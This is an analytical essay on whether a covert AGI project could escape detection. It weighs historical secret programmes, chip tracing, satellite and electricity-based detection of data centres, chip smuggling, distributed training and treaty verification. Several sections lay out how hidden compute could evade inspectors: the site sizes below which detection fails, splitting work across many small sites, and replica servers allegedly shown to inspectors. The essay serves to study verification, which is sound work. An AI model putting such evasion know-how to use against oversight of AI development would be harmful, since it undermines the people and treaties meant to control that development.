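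The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence against the second premise. It employed tens of thousands of people for about two decades, in breach of a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, and much of it was hidden behind civilian drug and vaccine research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. American officials were suspicious, but Western governments didn't grasp the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. It seems that a great many people can keep a secret if they are frightened enough of the state and their buildings have an innocent explanation, as a data centre does.

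In the American, Soviet and Syrian cases, a rival government knew before the public did. So the second premise, that someone would have noticed, is much stronger if "someone" means an intelligence agency than if it means the public. But the public can't tell whether the agencies have heard nothing or are keeping what they heard secret. Israel knew about the Syrian reactor for months before bombing it, and said nothing publicly until well afterward.

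The British case shows how long a tiny project can stay secret. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, a method that now helps secure the internet. Academics in the United States reinvented and published the method within a few years, but GCHQ kept its own work secret for another two decades. A government could presumably hide an important idea about AI for just as long, but it would probably still have to buy a lot of chips to turn the idea into AGI.

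Funding a secret AGI project would be a problem even for a superpower. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of today's roughly $30 trillion economy would be about $120 billion. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, mostly for AI. A secret American project funded at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would therefore have less than half of what these companies were expected to spend openly.

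In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine for making cutting-edge chips (reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’*, 2025). The machine uses extreme ultraviolet lithography, which etches the tiny patterns on a chip with light, according to The Blaze's *Inside China's plan to beat the US at big tech forever* (2026). China's need for such machines was already public. In 2018 a state newspaper had printed a list of 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, and the US-China commission notes that the list included lithography machines. Reporters therefore had a good idea of what to look for, and they found the machine while it was still a prototype.

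Outsiders have managed something similar with much less information. When China organised its military research around 16 national megaprojects, it kept three of them classified and unacknowledged. Outsiders knew that these three existed, and the specialists Richard Bitzinger and Michael Raska soon proposed laser fusion, satellite navigation and a hypersonic vehicle as candidates, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They may have been wrong about some of them.

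These cases suggest that a large AGI project could stay hidden from the public for several years, but that a rival's spies would have a decent chance of finding it sooner. The chance of such a project going unnoticed may therefore be above 50% for people who rely on newspapers and below 50% for those who can read intelligence reports.

### The case of Beijing Military City

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, suggested in his newsletter that a huge military complex under construction southwest of Beijing might be hiding AGI work. The Financial Times had revealed the site in January 2025 from satellite images. It covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon, and intelligence officers believe it could be a wartime bunker for the Chinese military, according to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*.

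Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues mostly from the site's suitability for such a program. The site has plenty of room, its official function explains the guards, and part of it seems to be underground, where satellites can't see. A nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. A single campus would also suit training large models, because communication delays between distant chips slow training.

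These are reasons why someone might choose the site, not evidence that anyone has. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there and that his review was "non-specialist". He adds that if the Communist Party had a covert AGI programme, it would try to conceal the evidence. That is surely true, but it means that a lack of evidence could never count against the theory.

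The bunker explanation, by contrast, has a precedent. Asia Times notes that China already has underground command centres, including one in southwest Beijing that state television reported on in 2017. Even Harris and Harris, who are very worried about Chinese superintelligence, describe the new complex as a refuge where the government could keep operating during a war.

Webster's size comparison is also doubtful. He compares the whole 1,500-acre complex with Meta's "~92 acre campus" in Louisiana, but 92 acres seems to be the floor area of Meta's buildings, about four million square feet. Meta's site covers more than 2,000 acres. A large site is useful for a data centre, but the 1,500-acre complex is not unusually large.

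A big, guarded, partly buried complex near the capital is about what you would expect to see whether or not it contained an AI cluster, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change anyone's estimate that there is a cluster inside. Webster claims only that the complex "may" be cover for a data centre, and the same could be said of many other military bases.

### Sabotage needs a target

Some strategists are counting on rival governments to find each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence has a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. The rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and would endanger everyone if it lost control of what it built. The state could quietly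 degrade the rival's training runs, attack its computers or, at worst, bomb its data centres. Because the rival can foresee this, they expect it to hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and a nuclear attack is obvious. Under MAIM, however, a state has to act before its rival's project is finished, so it must know that the project exists and roughly how far along it is. A well-hidden project would escape the threat. A government that takes the threat seriously therefore has a new reason to hide its work, and today's openness may not last.

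In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that deterrence requires states to observe their rivals' progress, which is hard to do. Spies can count chips and data centres, he argues, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is far harder to measure. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for an intelligence agency to follow, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying is also provocative, he adds, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal it.

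A false alarm or a missed warning could be disastrous. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

Arnold's best evidence is DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. If American intelligence could misjudge a known company with a public product, it could presumably misjudge a project that was trying to stay hidden.

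Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that Arnold describes dangers of any race to superintelligence. Without MAIM, states would still be guessing about one another, and with no agreed steps short of war, they might attack sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja also think rivals can already see a fair amount. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to get in. They expect self-improving AI to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

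They are right that poor visibility would make any race more dangerous. But a state that has promised to attack based on what it detects needs better intelligence than one that is only worried. Their point about heat is a good reply to Webster but a weaker one to Arnold, because heat helps a rival find the building, but the rival still has to work out what the computers inside are doing.

Lax security may not last either. As a project gets better at protecting itself against hackers and saboteurs, its rivals have fewer ways to stop it without missiles, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence based on missiles alone would be dangerously unstable.

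Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this is circular, because sabotage is supposed to be a response to some forbidden step, and a state may need the inspections to know whether its rival has taken that step. He also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined rival. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly.

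A former special-forces operator gave Harris and Harris a more alarming account, describing an attack costing under $30,000 that could shut a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. Both accounts could be right, since a state that loses one data centre may have others, including some its rival hasn't found.

Abecassis prefers to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, because rivals are more likely to see those steps. How much more likely depends on how small a dangerous project can be.

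## How large a project could stay hidden

A secret AGI project would have to hide its chips, the building that holds them and the electricity they use. A hundred thousand H100s draw about as much power as 100,000 American homes, while a hundred of them fit in a shipping container. So the second premise of the openness argument, that someone would have noticed, could be true only of big projects.

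### Counting the chips

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips exist because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. A hidden factory can't yet produce such chips, so a hidden project has to get them from the same supply as everyone else.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used data from the research group Epoch AI to see how many frontier AI chips have a known owner. Of about 20.2 million chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch had found the data centres for only 15% of the chips.

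The 15% figure comes from a search that covered only large sites and relied mostly on public sources, and Epoch AI has since found many more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its list of data centres puts coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 15% counts chips and the 46% counts computing power. In late November, Epoch AI listed 96 sites. The one with the most compute, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

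Untraced chips aren't necessarily hidden. Epoch estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing revenue by likely prices, then assigns chips to big buyers using company disclosures and press reports, rather than following individual chips from the factory. It puts the rest in a category called "Other", which would probably include 500 chips that a university bought openly.

Epoch AI's own mistakes can also inflate the "Other" category. Its *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group noticed it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which had inflated the category by around a million H100-equivalents. Estimates of total sales can be off too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales gives 2.54 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive put the figure at 3 million. A gap of nearly half a million chips can therefore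 arise without anyone hiding them.

A secret project can still use chips whose owner is known. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they rent much of it out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a rented chip to the cloud company rather than to the developer using it, so it doesn't show who is using Microsoft's chips or what they are training.

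Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace most of the missing 4.5 million chips and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, since a million of Nvidia's newer chips would have about twice the capacity of Colossus 2. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China together could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The other 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. Chip counts alone can't rule out a hidden project, so it is also necessary to search for the building that houses the chips.

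### What a data centre looks like from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and the cooling equipment usually sits outside or on the roof. Epoch looks for this equipment in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The power lines for such a load are visible even in public satellite images. Few other buildings use so much electricity, and most of those that do are well-documented industrial plants. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues suggest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that inspectors might visit every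 aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but produces about 10 megawatts of heat, which generally takes cooling towers or a large chiller plant to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such equipment looks odd on a building of that size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

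Cooling equipment no longer looks unusual when a project is as small as about 1,000 H100-equivalents, because a 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A project with 100 H100-equivalents needs only ordinary packaged air conditioners, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks similar | Can satellites find it if nobody is hiding it? |
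|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | A few smelters, refineries and steel mills | Almost certainly |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Some factories and cryptocurrency mines | Usually |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Rarely |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners | A large share of commercial buildings | Practically never |

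Small data centres also far outnumber large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A government could check every site in the first group within a year or two. Checking the second group would take much longer, and neither count includes other buildings that a searcher might mistake for data centres.

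Even large AI data centres don't always stand out. Cooling fans are the most useful outward sign of one, but Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, according to Epoch, and can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. A company can therefore build a large site without this sign even if it isn't trying to hide it, though Epoch expects the design to become rarer as chips run hotter.

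Epoch also tends to know roughly where to look. It learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, searched satellite images of Madison County, and recognised the buildings because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. A covert project would not announce its sites, so a searcher might have to examine a whole country instead of one county.

### The 10-megawatt line

Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as the size above which satellites can reliably detect data centres. Their only test of this is Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

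The four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could find half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The missed sites drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail below 4 megawatts or below 9.

The perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret too, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites that large were in the sample. If there were 20, a program that normally misses one in ten would still have about a 12% chance of finding them all. Clymer could score the program only on data centres that someone already knew about, and those are probably easier to find than disguised ones.

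False alarms also make detection harder. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give inspectors 5,900 false leads to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten concede that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis and that an intelligence agency might find smaller sites. Their argument about cooling is better evidence than the classifier because it gives a physical reason for large sites to stand out. But sites probably become easier to detect gradually as they get larger.

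### What electricity records add

Electricity records can reveal sites that satellites miss. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looks at sites with just 16 H100s. Including cooling, such a site would draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American households. That load would stand out on a home's electricity meter, so Parshall concentrates on commercial and industrial sites.

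An AI cluster in training uses nearly the same power day and night, but most businesses use much less when they are closed. Engineers measure how steady power use is with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. The load factor is about 0.5 for a typical business and would be close to 1 for a cluster that never stops. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

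Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, arguing that a 100-kilowatt load would go unnoticed among millions of medium-sized American businesses. But Parshall has better evidence on this point, finding that only about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts and that few of those run at full power all night.

Utilities have also located hidden electricity use in practice. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at up to 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility located the theft by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

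This works less well if the cluster draws its power through the meter of a much larger customer. Parshall thinks inspectors would then have to visit in person. The method also depends on honest grid data, and Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power. A government can get honest data when it wants to catch a company on its own territory, but the method would be much harder to use on a rival state, which could falsify its records or refuse to share them.

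### When someone is trying to hide it

A site is harder to detect if its owner disguises it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, but describe the uncertainty as large. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle with sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, if their owners have good security.

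*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed without anyone noticing. Microsoft ran a small underwater data centre with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company now operates small ones commercially.

Power and cooling turned out to be manageable underwater, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians on land can replug a faulty connection by hand, but the operator of an underwater site would need many spares or many trips to the seabed.

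Outsiders would have trouble finding an underwater cluster once it was running. Its heat would usually disperse before it warmed the surface enough to notice. Microphones might pick up its electrical transformers, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds. Teague and colleagues think detection is much more likely during construction or maintenance, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and satellites can track them. They think a hidden project is less likely to be on the seabed than underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

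Underground and disguised buildings are easier to build and maintain than underwater ones, so they matter more. Teague and colleagues suspect they would also be easier to detect once finished. It is unclear how much easier, because there is little public evidence about how well anyone can find a large data centre whose owner is trying to hide it.

### Chip smuggling

People have managed to hide chips. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

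Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of those, so more than half of the median estimate is inferred. Trade records give the estimate some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures rarely match exactly, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by differences in record-keeping.

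The known cases vary widely in size. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments together worth about $13.4 million. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Importing the hardware into Southeast Asia was not in itself evidence of smuggling.

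American prosecutors allege that some of Megaspeed's orders were part of a smuggling scheme. By the start of December 2026, the Justice Department had brought at least five prosecutions over Nvidia equipment bound for China (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*). On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of working with other businessmen to divert servers on Megaspeed's behalf (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The defendants allegedly showed American inspectors replica servers after shipping the real ones to China. At least one of the three defendants is still awaiting trial.

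Some customers in that case allegedly had ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Chinese resellers and start-ups have also told reporters that restricted chips were easy to get, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

No smuggled chips have been publicly traced to a hidden AGI project. If they really make up about a third of China's compute, many probably went to well-known firms and cloud providers, which have the most use for them. Those buyers would have had to hide where their chips came from, but not their AI work.

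Even so, smuggling weakens the second premise. A hidden project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 15% of Epoch's median estimate of the chips already smuggled. If the charges about the replica servers are true, an inspector can also visit the right building and still be fooled. Getting enough chips may be easier than finding somewhere to run them unnoticed.

### Why smaller projects are becoming more dangerous

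*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a job that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. The job would then fit in a building that looks like a supermarket, rather than needing a site that satellites can hardly miss.

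A hidden cluster that stayed the same size would fall steadily behind public developers, because Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months. The hidden project might still reach AGI eventually, if AGI requires a fixed level of capability, but a known company would probably get there first. A small hidden project is more worrying if a treaty has stopped the known companies.

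Stopping them would also let a hidden project take its time. A developer gains nothing from a very long training run if someone who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, will finish sooner. Parshall uses a standard formula for the longest run worth starting:

Longest worthwhile run, in years = 1 ÷ (growth in chip value for money + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Today's yearly multiples of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 give about four and a half months. For a strict international halt, Parshall assumes slower growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives about two years.

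With the extra time, a project needs far fewer chips. At the speed and efficiency Parshall assumes, a training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 20,000 H100s running for two years. By the same arithmetic, finishing in four and a half months would take about 107,000. A halt could therefore reduce the chips needed for this run from a number that is difficult to conceal to the middle of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out.

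### Spreading the work over many sites

A project could also split training across several smaller sites instead of using one large building. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally. This wastes some computing power, and nobody outside the AI companies seems to know how much it would waste when training a frontier model.

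Parshall works out what this would mean for an inspector in the United States. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the training limit in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' draft agreement, would need about 130 sites of 16 H100s each if it lasted two years. Parshall estimates that some 235,000 American buildings use enough electricity to mask such a site. If inspectors visit a random fraction f of them, the chance that they miss every one of k hidden sites is roughly:

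Chance of missing them all = (1 − f)^k

If there are about 130 hidden sites, inspectors would need to visit 2.3% of candidate sites over the two years to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is about 2,650 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that America's workplace safety agency already carries out.

A smaller project is harder to catch. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of catching it. If the project could also hide its sites inside much larger customers, they would need about 40,000 visits. Parshall's main figures assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips, which seems optimistic given the replica servers.

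More sites also mean more people who might reveal the project. Someone has to install the equipment, connect it to the internet and repair it, and landlords or electricians may wonder what it is for. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be very unlikely to keep such an operation secret. That seems right for a private group in a country that is looking for such operations. A government spreading a project across its own buildings would face much less risk of exposure by its own inspectors.

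### Research needs fewer chips than training

Besides a final training run, a secret project could look for better algorithms, which would reduce the compute it needs. Barnett listed 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, checked the original papers to see how much compute the researchers had used, and found that eight H100s were enough for about half of them.

Some of the most important innovations needed very little computing power. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, trained theirs on a single machine with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. A few of those nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for splitting a model across processors, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

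Barnett's figures probably make secret research look easier than it would be. They leave out failed experiments that were never published and most of the later work to test ideas in larger models. They also include innovations from as early as 2016, when everyone used less compute. The amount of hardware used to develop new ideas has been growing by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. That is more than a university laboratory usually has, but it would draw only about a megawatt, well below what Clymer's program could detect.

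Testing whether an idea works at scale could be harder to hide. Scher cites two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who say that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones. Scher also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that several of the most important algorithmic advances gave different benefits at small and large scales. A team with eight chips might therefore have a brilliant idea but be unable to tell whether it would work at scale.

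A hidden project could avoid part of that cost by copying published methods. Meta and DeepSeek published detailed accounts of how they trained the models in Barnett's study, so anyone can use methods those companies paid to test. As long as open developers keep publishing what works, a covert project can reserve its chips for testing methods they haven't tried.

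## Would a ban drive AGI development into hiding?

A ban on AGI development would probably drive most of the remaining work into hiding, but far less work would continue overall. The third premise of the openness argument, that the incentives to be public will last, is therefore safe to assume only while the work stays legal.

### What a ban would reverse

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from investors in November 2026 with a prospectus describing what it was building. If a treaty had made that work a crime, the prospectus would have been evidence against the company. An illegal project can't list its shares, advertise for researchers or sign up customers, and it has a strong reason to mislead the power company about what it is running.

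Today's openness is therefore weak evidence of how developers would behave under a ban. Shops sell whisky openly where it is legal, but Americans sold it secretly during Prohibition. The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against it.

But a company that went underground to evade a ban would lose its investors and revenue, and inspectors would already know where to find it. Most private developers would probably stop, or keep selling the models they already had. Scher points out that people and companies mostly obey the law, partly for fear of punishment, and that investors would pull out of a field where they could face legal action. He informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will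 be enforced.

Suppose nearly all AGI work is public today, and a ban would end 95% of it and drive most of the rest into secrecy. The result would look disastrous if measured by the share of AGI projects that are hidden, but much less serious if measured by the amount of hidden work.

Governments would probably do much of the AGI development that continued after a ban. The threat of prison deters a researcher at a start-up, but not one working on the orders of the government that would have to prosecute them.

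### A treaty nobody has signed

No treaty limits AGI development, and the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, are only starting to talk about one. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. In September the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Nothing announced so far limits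 training runs or lets inspectors count chips.

Most verification proposals assume a world in which AGI development is already limited. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research and policy now could make future agreements possible by reducing the cost of checking compliance and the security concerns it raises. Scher's catalogue of verification mechanisms is likewise meant for a future halt. Neither work depends on anyone hiding an AGI project today, so OpenAI's public pursuit of AGI does not undermine either one.

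A fairer objection is that the treaty may never come. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, has spent much of the past year designing a deal between the United States and China. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he discussed his team's estimate that this deal, or something like it, has a 5% to 20% chance of happening. If that is right, tools that are useful only under a treaty have at least an 80% chance of never being needed. They could still be worth building, since governments are unlikely to sign a deal they cannot check.

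### The MIRI draft

In 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

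The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. At the chip speed Parshall assumed when estimating training times, an owner with the permitted 16 H100s would need about nine days to do 10^22 FLOP and two and a half years to reach the 10^24 limit.

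The coalition would also ban research likely to lead toward superintelligence. A developer like OpenAI could go on selling its current models, but couldn't look for ways to build better ones.

Critics object that a government could sign a ban and then start a secret project. The MIRI team has replied that verification would find most cheating and that the threat of punishment would deter much of the rest. Inspectors would count new chips as they left the factory and trace existing ones through sales records, power use and tip-offs. Punishment could begin with sanctions and end with the destruction of the violator's data centres.

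Even so, some chips would go unmonitored. One member of the team guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but adds that nobody really knows. At the speed above, a project with 10,000 of them would pass the 10^24 limit in about a day and a half, and one with all 500,000 would pass it in about 42 minutes.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the draft, because the missing chips would have many owners and most of them would not be building AGI. But the chip controls still can't enforce the training limit against a government that has hidden a large share of the missing chips. Against that government, the treaty depends on finding the facility, catching the people involved or deterring the leaders.

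Researchers might be the easiest to watch. The same team member guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped frontier work, progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. Two willing governments could easily keep track of 500 people, though a third of the current rate is still fast. The limit on chips would slow research less, since about two-thirds of the innovations in Barnett's study needed less computing speed than the 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep.

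To make up for this, the draft lets inspectors check medium-sized training runs against a list of approved methods. A researcher could invent a new method using a few chips, but testing it with more than 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips would expose the work to inspectors. Someone cheating with unmonitored chips would escape this check.

The team is optimistic largely because it expects leaders who believe superintelligence would kill everyone to accept very intrusive inspections and to threaten war over a violation. Leaders who sign the treaty presumably hold that belief. But a treaty meant to last for decades also depends on their successors, some of whom will think the danger was exaggerated.

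A long halt would also leave governments unsure what a hidden project could achieve. One suggestion is that the coalition run a small, closely supervised project of its own, using only as many chips as it thinks a cheater could have, to see how far it gets. The MIRI team member has mixed feelings about this, understandably, since the coalition would be doing the research it had banned everyone else from doing.

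### How far would a cheat get?

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has tried to quantify an answer to that question. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the scenario's message as slowing superintelligence until the world is ready, because nobody can stop it for good.

Under Plan A, the group's recommended course, the United States and China would put nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. Companies would continue to train better models there, but under a shared ceiling on capability that rises over time. In the mid-2030s everyone would pause when AI reached about the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of around 2030. This is much looser than the MIRI draft, under which companies would stop advancing,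 so a hidden project would have to overtake companies that are still improving their models.

The group assumes that China would cheat if it could, that it would start diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the diversion and the American effort to trace the chips would be competent. Under these assumptions, the group is 80% confident that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. American spies might strongly suspect a violation well before they had proof.

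The hidden Chinese project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the project has about 0.25% of the total. About half of the world's chips are used for AI research, so the project has roughly 0.5% of the research compute.

One reader of the scenario calculated that this branch seemed to put superintelligence around 2044, and asked why the hidden project would need more than ten years to finish what open developers were only about a year from achieving when the deal took effect. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little of it. The AI Futures Project also tries to limit how many new algorithms the hidden project can pick up from outside.

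If research speed were proportional to compute, though, a project with one two-hundredth of the compute would need 200 years to do a year's work. The scenario's answer is far shorter, so it must allow for diminishing returns to compute, help from outside, or both. A simple formula gives a feel for how much this matters:

Years to do one year's work = (open research compute ÷ hidden compute)^a

Here *a* measures how strongly research speed depends on compute. Research speed rises in proportion to compute when *a* = 1 and doesn't depend on it when *a* = 0. This illustration is much cruder than the group's own model. It assumes all the hidden chips do research, and it leaves out leaked algorithms, which would help the hidden project, and broken chips, which would hurt it.

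| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Years if *a* = 1/3 | Years if *a* = 1/2 | Years if *a* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 22 | 63 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 6 | 14 | 34 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3 | 6 | 11 |

With 500,000 hidden chips, *a* = 1/2 gives 14 years, which happens to match the scenario's date of 2044, while *a* = 1/3 gives 6 years. Nobody has measured *a* for frontier research. Scher notes that earlier work disagrees about how much a compute shortage would slow automated AI research. The frontier companies could probably settle the question, but they have not done so publicly.

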